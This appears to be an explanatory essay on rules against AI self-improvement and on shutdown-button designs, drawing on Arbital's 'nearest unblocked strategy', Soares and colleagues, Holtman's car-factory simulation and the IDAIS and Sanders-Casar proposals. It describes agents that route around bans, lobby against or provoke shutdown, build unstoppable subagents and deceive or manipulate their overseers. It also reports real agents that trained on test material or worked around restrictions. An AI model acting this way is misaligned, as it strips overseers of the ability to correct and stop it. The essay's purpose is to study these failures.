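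The bottom row of the table suggests which tests could work in practice. Location did badly as an account of what an agent is, but the office can check it just by comparing files. Permissions and leftover files are almost as easy to check. The equipment test is the best of the six in theory, but it requires the office to find out who will use each script and for what. Judging whether something has goals is harder still.

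The comparison with voting age also has a weakness, because the sorter can choose where to save a script, whereas nobody can choose to turn 18 early. If the rule covers one folder, a sorter that follows the rule will use another. A conventional line works better when it covers something the agent can't do elsewhere, such as taking files out of the office's only inbox. If permissions that the sorter can't edit allow only the sorter to do this, no successor can take over the whole job, though the sorter could still take files out and pass them to another program.

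## Why do narrow bans on self-modification fail, and how are actual rules worded?

Suppose the office defines self-modification as any change to the sorter's weights or control code, and forbids it. The sorter obeys, but it still has the same files to sort and still gains from sorting them better, so it turns to the best method the rule allows.

The ban's effect depends on how good that method is. For the agent with 20 steps left, carrying on unchanged brings 120 points, self-modification 195 and building an outside program 165. If the office bans only self-modification, the agent builds the program. If the office bans programs too, the agent can keep notes. Suppose notes raise its earnings to 8 points a step and take 4 points to set up, for a total of 20 × 8 − 4 = 156. If the office also bans notes, the agent might read each doubtful file twice. Suppose this earns 7 points a step with no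 setup, for a total of 140.

| What the office forbids | Agent's best remaining option | Total | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Self-modification | 195 | 75 |
| Self-modification | Building a program | 165 | 45 |
| Programs as well | Keeping notes | 156 | 36 |
| Notes as well | Reading doubtful files twice | 140 | 20 |
| Rereading as well | Carrying on unchanged | 120 | 0 |

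If *A* is the set of everything the agent could do, *B* the part that the office forbids and *V*(*a*) the total for option *a*, then a ban lowers the agent's total by

max<sub>*a* ∈ *A*</sub> *V*(*a*) − max<sub>*a* ∈ *A* without *B*</sub> *V*(*a*)

That is the gap between the best option overall and the best one still allowed. Forbidding programs is drastic, since few agents are much use without them, yet here it takes away only 9 points. The gain disappears only when the office has forbidden every option that beats carrying on, including having its sorter read carefully.

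Long lists also miss options. If the office has an independent 90% chance of thinking of each better option, it will list all of them 35% of the time when there are ten and 12% of the time when there are twenty.

A penalty works no better than a ban. With a 20-point penalty, the agent still modifies itself, because that earns it 175 points and building a substitute earns 165. Once the penalty passes 30 points, the agent builds the substitute instead, and raising the penalty further has no effect.

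Whether this counts as failure depends on what the office was worried about. If it feared an agent with weights that nobody can read, or one that might train away its own safety habits, then a sorter that leaves its weights alone and writes a short script has done what the office hoped. A ban on editing weights is a good way to keep them unchanged but a poor way to stop the agent from improving, which is usually what worries people about self-improving AI.

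A ban that works at first can also fail once agents get better at building. If we ignore notes and rereading, an agent whose programs earn at most 7.75 points a step gains nothing by building them, so a ban on self-modification holds its score at 120. With a program that earns 9 points a step, the agent reaches 145 despite the ban. An office that tested the ban only on the weaker builder would conclude that it worked. Real agents seem to be getting better at building quickly, since the best agents' gains on PostTrainBench doubled between March and November 2026.

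### Nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". The page *Nearest unblocked strategy* on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, describes the pattern and includes a case of external construction.

In one thought experiment, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it organizes files and tells jokes. With more computing power, it discovers that giving people heroin would raise its score, so the programmers subtract 100 points for doing that. It moves on to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on the list. The programmers eventually write a penalty that covers the AI forcibly giving anyone any mind-altering drug. The AI then plans to build an external system to do it, because the penalty applies only to the AI's own actions. When the programmers extend the penalty to machines in general,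 the AI considers paying people.

After a few more rounds, the AI goes back to the garbage, and all seems well. Then it becomes too capable for anyone to edit it against its will, and notices another option that nobody has penalized.

In general terms, the AI has a goal *U*<sub>i</sub>, and the best plan it can find, *X*<sub>i</sub>, is one that people dislike. They add a penalty *P*<sub>i</sub>, which gives a new goal *U*<sub>i+1</sub>, and the AI settles on an acceptable plan. When the AI becomes smarter, it can find more plans. The best of these, *X*<sub>i+1</sub>, is usually *X*<sub>i</sub> with the smallest change that avoids *P*<sub>i</sub>. Acceptable behavior after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch worked, because it may last only until the AI next improves.

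Arbital gives three preconditions for this, and they are worth taking seriously because most of the replies to the argument attack one of them:

1. The AI searches for plans by their results, so that a plan similar to the forbidden one can turn up for the same reason the forbidden one did.
2. The domain is too rich for anyone to be sure of having described all the forbidden plan's neighbors.
3. The people writing the rules can't state exactly what they value in that domain.

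Tic-tac-toe does not meet the second condition. If a player may not take the center, anyone can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works like the center. Chess is far too complicated for that kind of check, but it does not meet the third condition, because a program can use an exact definition of checkmate instead of a list of bad moves.

The document sorter easily meets the second condition, since its options include any program that the office's computer can run. It also meets the third, because nobody at the office can define a correct category for every possible file, and the six tests for self-modification suggest that nobody can define the forbidden act very well either. It is less certain whether the sorter meets the first condition.

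When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses that expect no punishment for obeying only the letter of the law also often switch to something very similar. Arbital treats this analogy as imperfect, which seems right because companies know that the legislature meant more than it wrote and choose to ignore it, whereas the AI in the story has never had any goal except the one in its utility function.

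The page recommends that programmers allow only named plans and forbid the rest, instead of allowing everything except some named plans. Suppose the office permits the sorter to read files, reread them and assign categories, and nothing else. The agent in the example then earns 140, and the office doesn't have to think of notes, programs or self-modification. A gap in this kind of list makes the agent less useful instead of less safe. However, the agent can't do anything the office failed to foresee, including the things that make a general-purpose agent worth having. For example, the office might have welcomed the script in the 165-point row.

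### Why not put the ban in the agent's goal?

An office could also try to make the sorter dislike self-modification. Omohundro imagined designers who did this by giving their system a revulsion to changing its own code. Soares and colleagues considered a fuller version, in which the designers subtract points from the agent's score for deception, manipulation, blocking the shutdown button, and building new agents without one.

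They thought this would generally fail. An agent might maximize *U* but believe that its programmers meant it to maximize a different function, *U**. If the programmers find out, they may change its goal, which would be a bad outcome by the standard of *U*. The agent therefore gains if they go on thinking that *U* and *U** are the same. A penalty for deception doesn't remove that gain, and only gives the agent a reason to look for some unusual way of influencing people's beliefs that doesn't match the definition of deception in its code.

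The penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons has the same weakness, because it needs a definition of "new agent". A few lines of control code determine whether the trained model that the sorter might use counts as a tool or a subagent.

Soares and colleagues also object to the search itself, even if it finds nothing. They think any code that looks for ways around its programmers is dangerous, because a system that does this has interests that conflict with theirs. Programmers make a mistake by running such a search, however confident they are that it will fail. Soares and colleagues compare the system to a toaster that burns bread, which nobody would fix by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

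Searches do produce results that their designers did not anticipate. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects designs, to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One winning design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The algorithm kept whatever scored well, without any intent to cheat or knowledge of radios.

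Simply leaving the agent unsure of its goal doesn't help either. In another of their examples, an agent has to maximize people's inner satisfaction and must learn from experience what that involves. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people, because none of its uncertainty is about whether the programmers' formula was a mistake.

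The toaster argument is strong when the agent's search is hostile, such as a search for ways to mislead people. It is less convincing for the sorter, which searches for better ways to sort files. The office wants it to do that, and it would do so with or without a ban on self-modification. The ban only removes one of the possible answers. An agent that complies with the ban by writing a readable script isn't necessarily working against anybody.

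There is also no better safeguard available. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that never has an incentive to resist, but they wrote that they were not close to formalizing an agent that understands it might be flawed. Until someone does, a lock on the weights file is still better than no lock, though their argument is a strong reason not to rely on the lock alone.

### Does the argument fit real agents?

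The incentive argument depends on the agent comparing its options and taking the best one, but many current agents don't look very hard for better options. In Xia and colleagues' tests, Claude gained almost nothing from toolmaking without a reminder after each step, and some of Liu's smaller models never edited their weights although they were free to. Agents like these might just continue at 120 after a ban.

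A commenter on the Arbital page, named Paul, raises a related objection. He agrees that a system built to maximize something, with penalties for bad ways of doing it, is doomed, but he doubts that sensible people will build one. He would tend to say that the nearest unblocked strategy isn't a problem, in the sense that any design that suffers from it is unworkable for many other reasons. Someone replies that their real disagreement may be about whether advanced agents will pick the best option from a rich set of possibilities at all. Paul's alternative is an agent that does what a person would approve of. The reply is that such an agent will probably turn out to contain a search too, once someone fills in the details.

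Today's agents don't have an explicit utility function, which favors Paul. But they search harder when a score depends on it, as the PostTrainBench agents that trained on test material did. Stronger agents also tend to search better, so the assumption is becoming more realistic with each generation.

The search can also happen outside the agent. The genetic algorithm that produced the radio searched from outside, over circuits that only oscillated. Similarly, a company can try many scaffolds and keep the one with the best results. If a rule prevents its models from editing their own weights, the company will still find other changes that work, even if the models have no goals of their own.

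Another reply is that the agent will look for substitutes, but the ban still reduces what it can gain. In the example, the ban removes 30 of the 75 points the agent could have gained. The figure varies widely for real systems. Going by the results of Hebbar and colleagues, a ban on weight changes would have removed just over a third of their system's improvement on the legal task and nearly all of it on the graphics-processor task, at least until somebody found the fast program by other means. This may be enough for an office that wants to slow an agent down while people study it.

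A narrow ban also makes a breach easy to recognize. If the nightly check shows that the weights file has changed, the agent has broken the rule. That is also a warning, because an agent that breaks one clear rule may be breaking others. A breach of a rule such as "do not become much more capable" is harder to recognize, because the office would have to measure capability, choose a threshold and then decide whether a lucky week counted as crossing it.

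The incentive argument doesn't rebut this reply, because it is about what an agent will do within the rules and has little bearing on how people notice when the agent breaks them.

The most hopeful reply is that developers can train a model to follow a rule's purpose. A clerk told not to rewrite the procedures manual doesn't usually conclude that writing a second one is fine. Modern language models are trained on a lot of text about what people mean by their rules, and can often explain the purpose of a ban quite well.

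Arbital discusses the instruction "Do this, but not in some weird, worthless way." It works only for an agent that already has the whole concept of "worthless", a simple word for something very complicated, much as "poisonous" is one word for an enormous and irregular set of molecules. An agent without the concept may keep finding new worthless ways to comply, which can seem perverse. Language models have learned far more of these concepts than the page allows for, so this part of the argument has weakened. It is still unclear whether a model that understands an instruction's purpose will act on it when its task conflicts with that purpose.

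The evidence on whether models respect a restriction's purpose is mixed. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In a separate report on incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic found that its models' harmful actions all came from attempts to solve the assigned exercise, and that some of the models tried to stop. Companies investigate the cases that go wrong, so these reports can't show how often models respect a restriction's purpose, but they do show that models don't do so reliably. This behavior can also weaken over time. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after it read its own notes, and notes are among the substitutes that a narrow ban still allows.

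### What real rules name

People who write rules about AI improvement can name an act, such as an AI editing itself, a product, such as a new AI system, or an effect, such as faster AI research. The incentive argument applies most directly to rules that name only an act.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) proposed a rule that covers more than the act of self-modification. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Yaqin and Stuart Russell started this series of meetings in 2023. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, proposes five red lines. The first rules out any AI system that could make copies or better versions of itself without people's express approval and help. This red line covers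 exact copies and also "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

That second sentence covers successors, which a ban on self-modification misses. The rule also concerns what a system is able to do, so a developer could breach it with an AI that has never tried to copy itself. It requires human assistance as well as approval, so it isn't enough for a person to click a button while the AI does all the work.

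But the statement doesn't specify how much human assistance is enough. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code while people choose most of the goals, which probably counts. It is less clear whether it would still count if Claude wrote all the code and people chose only a few of the goals.

The line also leaves out anything weaker than its builder. The small models that agents train in PostTrainBench are much less capable than the agents, so the second sentence doesn't cover them, and it doesn't cover scripts either. The first sentence might cover both if "improve itself" includes improving through tools, but then it would also cover the sorter's notes. With subagents, the line may cover too much. A subagent that runs on the same model as its parent is close to an exact copy, and coding products start such subagents many times a day. Presumably a user who turns the feature on has approved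 it.

Two of the other red lines help close the gaps. One forbids an AI to unduly increase its power and influence, whatever the means. The second forbids it to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross the other lines. For enforcement, the statement calls for governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and for developers to show that their systems won't cross the lines. The statement is a non-binding proposal by scientists.

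### The American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses all three kinds of wording. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026, and it is not yet law.

The Sanders bill mainly targets a product. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it bans any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), had a wider definition, which covered systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks and any that "can easily be modified" to do so. Under that wording, a model could be illegal because a better scaffold would let it match human performance.

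The bill also bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The ban covers deployment inside a company. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these traits include the capacity to modify its own functions, to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The first trait on the list, quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

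The trait about research covers what a ban on self-modification misses, because it applies whether an AI speeds up research by editing itself, writing tools or training its successor. The trait about modifying its own functions is much more like a narrow ban, and its boundary is unclear. A strict reading might cover only systems that can change their weights or code, while a loose one would cover any agent that can write itself a note.

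Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, complains that "recursive self-improvement" appears in it only once and without a definition. Its stronger point is that the bill would outlaw models people already use, if the sponsors' press release is right that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Whether the doubling in speed that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "great" acceleration is debatable, but a system that automates research meets the bill's definition regardless of how much it speeds up the work. The sponsors may not see this as a defect, since they also want an immediate pause on advanced AI. Still, the bill covers far more than a rule against AI systems that edit themselves would.

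The pause instead applies to systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations and, according to Stan, would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and clear rules in place. Training operations are easy to count, but the count misses improvements that need no training. ELITE made its large gains by revising its scaffold, tools and memory, which would have added nothing to the count. The list of precursor traits has to cover this gap, along with another provision in the summary by Sanders and Casar, which sets penalties for anyone who attempts to "violate or circumvent" the prohibitions. That clause is meant to stop people from turning to the nearest unblocked strategy. Courts would have to decide what the ban was meant to prevent, and the clause works by deterring people and companies with penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

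The Beijing statement and the bill compare like this:

| Rule | Names an act? | Names a product? | Names an effect? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, March 2024 | Copying or improving itself without human approval and assistance | New AI systems as able as the builder or abler | No | Scripts and weaker models; how much human assistance is enough |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | The capacity to modify its own functions | Superintelligence | Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | A definition of recursive self-improvement |

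### Rules that name an effect

A rule that names a forbidden effect does not need an endless list of forbidden methods. Suppose the office in the example forbids any method that brings the agent's total above 150. That rule excludes self-modification, programs and notes but allows rereading, without mentioning any of them. It would also exclude a better method that nobody has thought of yet.

The difficulty is now measurement, because the office has to know the agent's total and can't check compliance by comparing two copies of a file. Whoever is subject to the rule also has a reason to care about the measured total, which may differ from the true one. The Beijing statement partly addresses this with a red line on deception, which protects people's ability to judge whether the other red lines have been crossed. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research,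 but even METR's staff, using the company's internal data, could only estimate the speedup within a wide range.

A rule against an effect, such as faster AI research, must also identify how much of it an AI caused, because better chips, more staff or an ordinary program that schedules jobs efficiently can speed up research too. METR's staff were much less sure how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI than they were of the acceleration itself.

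Casar told an interviewer in November that he would like the next Congress to take up a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, and that he thought it might win some Republican votes. The bill's drafters would have to define recursive self-improvement.

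## Does an agent that accepts shutdown build only things that accept shutdown?

Besides constraining an agent from outside with laws or office rules, designers can shape its goal so that it stops when people tell it to. This helps only if the things it has built stop too.

This is why one of the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button covers subagents and successors. The main design they studied fails this condition completely because of the same feature that makes the rest of the design work.

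### Making the agent indifferent to the button

The agent in the model takes one action, *a*<sub>1</sub>, before people press the button or leave it alone, and another after. The function *U*<sub>N</sub> scores the outcome if nobody presses the button, and *U*<sub>S</sub> scores it if somebody does. To keep the agent from steering towards either case, the designers need to make it expect the same score from both.

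A shutdown reward that is right at the start can become wrong as the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins the lottery, it can achieve much more by staying on, which gives it a reason to protect itself from the button. If it suffers a large loss, it may prefer shutdown.

Soares and colleagues therefore adapted a technique called utility indifference, which keeps the balance up to date. It came from one of the paper's own authors, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had dealt with agents that learn their values from people and can gain by manipulating what they learn. In the shutdown model, the technique adds a correction *f* to the agent's score whenever somebody presses the button:

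*f*(*a*<sub>1</sub>) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*<sub>1</sub>] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*<sub>1</sub>]

E stands for the expected value, given the agent's first action. The correction is the value the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, minus the value it expects from shutting down. If an agent expects 80 points from carrying on and 10 from shutting down, the correction is 70. A press then gives it 10 + 70 = 80 points, the same as it would have expected without one.

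This agent shuts down when somebody presses the button. The correction depends only on the first action, so it is already fixed when the agent chooses its final action, and shutting down is still the best way to raise *U*<sub>S</sub>. When choosing its first action, the agent won't give up any *U*<sub>N</sub> points to make a press more or less likely.

### The heavy machinery

Soares and colleagues then imagine that the agent is starting a construction project in which software it writes will control all the heavy machinery. The agent could write the software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the button, but this takes a little extra time and computing power.

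In a made-up example, software that obeys the shutdown button is worth 99 points if nobody presses the button and 0 if somebody does. Software that ignores the button is quicker to write, so it is worth 100 points if nobody presses the button, but −1,000 if somebody does, because the machines keep running.

| Software | Score if nobody presses | Shutdown score | Correction | Score if somebody presses |
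|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 99 | 0 | 99 − 0 = 99 | 0 + 99 = 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100 | −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 |

The agent gets 99 points if it builds the software that obeys the shutdown button and 100 if it builds the software that doesn't, whether or not the button is pressed, so it builds the software that doesn't. It would make the same choice if the shutdown score were −1,000,000, because the correction would be 1,000,100 and the agent would still get 100. Soares and colleagues prove in their Theorem 6 that, in general, the agent prefers the action with the higher normal value, no matter how small its advantage or how bad the result after a press.

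An agent without the correction would do better here. If it put the chance of a press at 10%, it would expect 0.9 × 99 = 89.1 points from the obedient software and 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 from the other. It would choose the obedient software whenever it put the chance of a press above about one in a thousand. But it would also give up as many as 9.9 points to keep people away from the button. The correction removes this motive by making the agent indifferent to what happens after a press, which also removes its reason to write obedient software.

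The same design can lead the agent to build something that presses the agent's button. Before the press, the agent behaves as if it believed that nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But if it builds a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent calculates its expected score by assuming no press, so it expects 10 with the arm and builds it. In a more serious setting, an agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after any disappointment, so that people press the button.

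### What obedience is worth

Two of the conditions conflict in the machinery case. One requires the agent to pass on its obedience, and another requires it to maximize *U*<sub>N</sub> apart from that. A pure *U*<sub>N</sub> maximizer takes the software worth 100, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until somebody presses the button can't give up even one point for obedience.

Relaxing the second requirement means deciding how much obedience is worth. Giving up 1 point in 100 seems obviously right, but giving up 99 probably doesn't. Soares and colleagues leave the question open, but they rule out telling the agent to preserve shutdown above everything else. An agent told to do that, such as a sorter, might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked, and never do any sorting.

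They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical presses might fix the coin problem, but saw the machinery problem as harder because compensating the agent is central to how indifference works. They report that Armstrong's own version avoids the machinery failure, but that the agent then acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

Another possible solution is to put the concern into *U*<sub>N</sub>. The agent follows that function faithfully, so if *U*<sub>N</sub> deducted 5 points for software that nobody can stop, the obedient software would win by 99 to 95. Rubi Hudson, who later wrote *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes something close to this in *Simplifying Corrigibility*. Hudson thinks only one part of corrigibility, not resisting shutdown, is unnatural for a goal-pursuing agent. Hudson groups building an AI that nobody can stop with launching a nuclear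 war or steering an asteroid into the Earth, as terrible things that an agent shouldn't do for ordinary reasons. A base goal that favors small, reversible changes would rule out all of them.

This makes the theoretical problem smaller, but Hudson concedes that nobody has such a goal ready to use. The question of how many points to assign also comes back, since someone has to choose the 5. One reader of the post asked how a goal that scores the state of the universe in 100 years could register whether an AI had manipulated someone in 2032. A similar problem arises with machinery that would have ignored the button, because if nobody ever presses it, that machinery may look the same as machinery that would have obeyed.

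### A simulated car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020, first released in 2019) tested ideas of this kind in a small simulated world. An agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps, and in each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. Petrol cars are worth 2 points each at first, and electric cars are always worth 1. People gradually discover the disadvantages of petrol cars, and after six steps they press a button that makes each new petrol car worth −2. The agent can also build nine petrol cars in a step and spend the rest of its effort lobbying people to press the button earlier or later.

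The simulated agent predicts its world perfectly, so the results show what each design rewards, not what an imperfect agent would do. Without a correction, the agent lobbies to delay the press whenever lobbying has any effect. Holtman's correction resembles the one above but compares the two goals starting at the press rather than at the action before it. With it, the agent does not lobby at any of the lobbying strengths shown.

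Holtman also thought that part of the machinery result came from the way Soares and colleagues modeled the agent. In their model, the agent's utility function is outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman stored the agent's goal inside the simulated world and offered the agent actions that would rewrite that goal. The agent accepted or ignored rewrites that wouldn't affect its behavior. It refused any that would, including changes to the part of its goal that takes over after the button press.

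So the corrected agent protects its shutdown behavior when it modifies itself, but not when it builds machinery. This is because the deduction depends on what an agent with the proper shutdown goal could have earned after the press. Suppose that amount is 50 points. If the agent has rewritten its goal and earns only 20, the deduction is still 50, so the rewrite loses it 30 points. But if the agent has built a machine that nobody can stop, even an agent with the proper goal could earn only 20. The deduction then falls to 20, and the agent loses nothing. The compensation covers any damage already in the world when somebody presses the button, including damage from what the agent has built.

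This protection has limits. Holtman's simulation includes a cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. With a 10,000-point penalty for any change to its goal, the agent holds out until the offer passes 5,000 cars. But a penalty that high might lead an agent to pour resources into guarding its goal against giant meteorites, or to give in to anyone who threatens to alter it.

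### The second assembly line

In the experiment closest to the machinery case, the agent can build a second assembly line, run by a subagent, that makes only petrol cars. One type of subagent stops when the main agent sends a signal. The other can't process signals and keeps making petrol cars no matter what. Both types cost the same to build.

| Design of the main agent | Does it lobby? | Which subagent does it build? |
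|---|---|---|
| No correction | Yes | The one that stops |
| Full correction | No | Either, since it is indifferent |
| 90% of the correction | Yes, weakly | The one that stops |
| Full correction and an added penalty | No | The one that stops |

The agent with the full correction is indifferent only because the two subagents cost the same. If the one that stops were even slightly more expensive, the agent would build the other, as in the machinery case. With 90% of the correction, the agent cares a little about what happens after the press, which is enough to make it avoid the unstoppable line but also enough to make it lobby.

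The added penalty works better. At each step before the press, it deducts 10,000 points if an agent with the shutdown goal, starting from the current state of the world, could expect fewer than 5 points. The unstoppable line triggers it, because ten unwanted petrol cars a step lose 20 points while the main line's ten electric cars earn only 10. The penalty doesn't depend on when the press happens, so the agent can't gain by lobbying. This essentially puts the concern into the normal goal.

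Holtman first added the penalty to solve a different problem. In another run, an outside process was going to disable electric-car production at step 10, and the agent could prevent this by giving up one petrol car at step 3. Without the penalty, the corrected agent didn't give up the car. After the button press, it made electric cars for three steps, until the process disabled production and left it with nothing useful to do. With the penalty, it gave up the car. An agent has to look after the equipment it will need for shutdown, as well as avoid building things that prevent shutdown.

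While trying to complete a proof, Holtman realized that even the agent with the penalty had a reason to undermine its own shutdown by building a machine. The machine would read the agent's stored goal and sabotage electric-car production if it found the pure shutdown goal. The real agent always stores the combined goal, so the machine would never act. But the deduction is calculated by imagining an agent with the pure shutdown goal, and in that imagined world the machine sabotages production, which shrinks the deduction. The agent can therefore gain from having its shutdown button pressed early, so it lobbies for that. Holtman repaired the design by having the imagined agent store the same goal as the real one, so that no machine can distinguish them.

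The penalty also misses subagents that do only part of the job. Suppose the new line makes petrol engines instead of whole cars. The shutdown goal deducts points for finished petrol cars but not for engines, so an engine line that can't be stopped doesn't lower the score. None of the four agents has any reason to give it a stop function. After the button press, the factory could switch to electric cars while the line kept making petrol engines.

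### Engines, markets and a hobby club

Holtman states that the final design meets all five conditions of Soares and colleagues, plus a sixth about keeping shutdown equipment working. Given some assumptions about the world, the proofs show that the agent pursues its normal goal until the shutdown button is pressed and then shuts down. For subagents with partial jobs, however, Holtman relies on an expectation that advanced agents will usually prefer subagents they can control. An agent in an unpredictable world doesn't know which subgoals it will have next month, so a subagent it can stop and redirect is more useful to it than one it can't.

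This expectation is plausible for large, long-lasting subagents. But it gives the agent a reason to keep control only for its own purposes, and people need more than that. The engine line could have a working stop function that the agent never uses after someone presses the shutdown button, because the shutdown goal doesn't cover engines. The expectation is also weaker for easily replaced things with one fixed job. The sorter has little reason to make a throwaway script easy to redirect when it can write another in seconds.

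If agents build subagents mostly from parts bought on the open market, society could make sure that parts with built-in stop functions are always cheaper. This remedy doesn't depend on the agent's foresight, and it would work surprisingly well on an indifferent agent. In the machinery example, the agent ignored a loss of 1,000 points after a press but acted on a difference of 1 point before it, so a discount of 2 points on obedient software would change its choice. But that agent wrote its own software, as does the sorter, and a discount on parts has little effect on an agent that can make its own.

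Holtman also considers extending the shutdown goal to deduct points for any subagent that the main agent created and that nobody can stop. This would cover the engine line, but it requires definitions of "created by the agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. Holtman uses a hobby club to illustrate why this is hard.

Suppose the agent starts and subsidizes a club where people build petrol engines for fun, and the engines go into the agent's cars. Then somebody presses the shutdown button. The agent will probably end the subsidies, but it isn't clear whether it may disband the club. If it may, and the members start another with their own money, it isn't clear whether the agent has to stop them. The agent did create the club, in the sense that the club wouldn't exist without it. But the members have their own reasons for being there, and a shutdown command that required a machine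 to break up their meetings would do more harm than the engines do.

Holtman suggests that an agent could use property rights to keep its own processes separate from everyone else's. "Stop" could then mean reducing basic physical quantities, such as motion and certain kinds of energy conversion, in the parts of the world the agent owns. This works fairly well for a factory but badly for software. The sorter owns nothing, since all its scripts run on the office's computers. A script waiting for its timer uses almost no energy, so it would count as stopped at night and then start moving files again in the morning.

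Stopping everything at once can also be a mistake. Soares and colleagues ask what should happen if the agent is partway through constructing a building. Halting the machinery immediately might endanger people nearby, but taking down everything the agent has started would keep parts of it active for hours or days after it was told to shut down.

In the end, Holtman prefers a design in which the button makes the agent accept a new goal instead of stopping everything. People could write that goal after seeing what the agent had built, and name the engine line directly, so they wouldn't have to define shutdown in advance for things nobody has imagined. But they would have to know that the engine line exists, and the agent would have to have kept some way of stopping it.

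### Which agents have a reason to build obedient subagents?

Armstrong returned to the question in a short post, *Corrigibility thoughts I*, and concluded that the trouble isn't really about subagents. An agent might have the goal of promoting paperclips, and its operators may later change that goal to promoting staples. The agent can invest in a paperclip company or a staple company. In one version, it buys either paperclip shares it can never sell or shares it can trade later. In another, it hands its investments to a subagent that either cares only about paperclips or will accept a change to staples.

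The unsellable shares have the same effect as the stubborn subagent, and the tradable shares the same effect as the obedient one. Armstrong thinks that in most simple models a choice of subagents can replace a set of options in this way. Requiring an agent to build only obedient subagents therefore has to mean requiring it to keep later decisions open, whatever it uses to make them.

Armstrong then adds options that sacrifice almost everything except paperclips. The numbers are each option's value to the paperclip goal and the staple goal, and "or" marks a choice the agent has kept open.

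| Option | Paperclip value | Staple value |
|---|---|---|
| A: locked into paperclips | 100 | 0 |
| B: able to switch | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 |
| C: slightly more paperclips, most of the world destroyed | 101 | −1,000,000 |
| D: like C, but able to switch | 101 or 0 | −1,000,000 or −999,000 |

If the operators are almost certain to change the goal to staples, B is far better than C. But an agent that cares only about paperclips until the change will take C for the extra point. A general preference for flexibility doesn't help, because D keeps the most outcomes open and is still a disaster. Armstrong concludes that the agent must care at least a little, from the start, about every goal it might later have. Otherwise, giving it more options can lower its expected utility.

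The argument judges each option by the goal the agent will have after the change, which is the operators' point of view and not the paperclip agent's. It also assumes that paperclip and staple values can be compared on a common scale. Armstrong assumes that the change is nearly certain, but the example only requires the chance of a change to exceed about one in a million, since C is then worse than B in expectation.

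Swapping between options and subagents also works more cleanly for shares than for software. Locked shares do nothing further, but a subagent that cares only about paperclips might buy the staple company and close it. Armstrong warns that although some of the results are formal, the boundaries of the model are very unclear.

"At least a little" is also a minimum, and it doesn't guarantee good choices. Suppose the agent adds two millionths of the staple value to its paperclip score. Option C then scores 101 − 2 = 99, so the agent prefers B at 100. But it would still accept an option worth 101 to paperclips and −400,000 to staples, which scores 100.2. To avoid every bad bargain of this kind, the agent would have to weight each goal by how likely it is to have that goal later.

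This explains why the indifferent agent builds machinery that won't stop. It doesn't care about the shutdown goal until the button is pressed. Holtman's agent with 90% of the correction cares a little and chooses the right subagent, but it also lobbies, because how much it cares depends on the chance of a press, which it can influence. The agent needs to care about shutdown by an amount that its own actions can't change.

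Another form of indifference, called causal indifference, does this. The agent plans for two worlds, one in which something outside its control sets the button to "pressed" and one in which it sets the button to "not pressed", and adds up its scores in both (Carey and Everitt, 2023, *Human Control*). In the machinery case, obedient software scores 99 + 0 = 99 and the other software scores 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the agent writes the obedient software. It gains nothing by influencing the button. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent will shut down properly when told to, subagents included, if at least one available plan allows this and the agent's best plans leave people well enough informed to ask for shutdown when they should.

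The last assumption can easily fail. Carey and Everitt give an example in which an agent can manipulate its operator, who then sometimes fails to request shutdown despite wanting it. Both kinds of indifferent agent choose to manipulate. Carey and Everitt credit the indifference approach to Jessica Taylor. Her paper *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* traces the approach's problems to the agent's strange beliefs about how pressing the shutdown button relates to what people intend. An agent that plans for button presses that have no cause learns little about why people would press the button.

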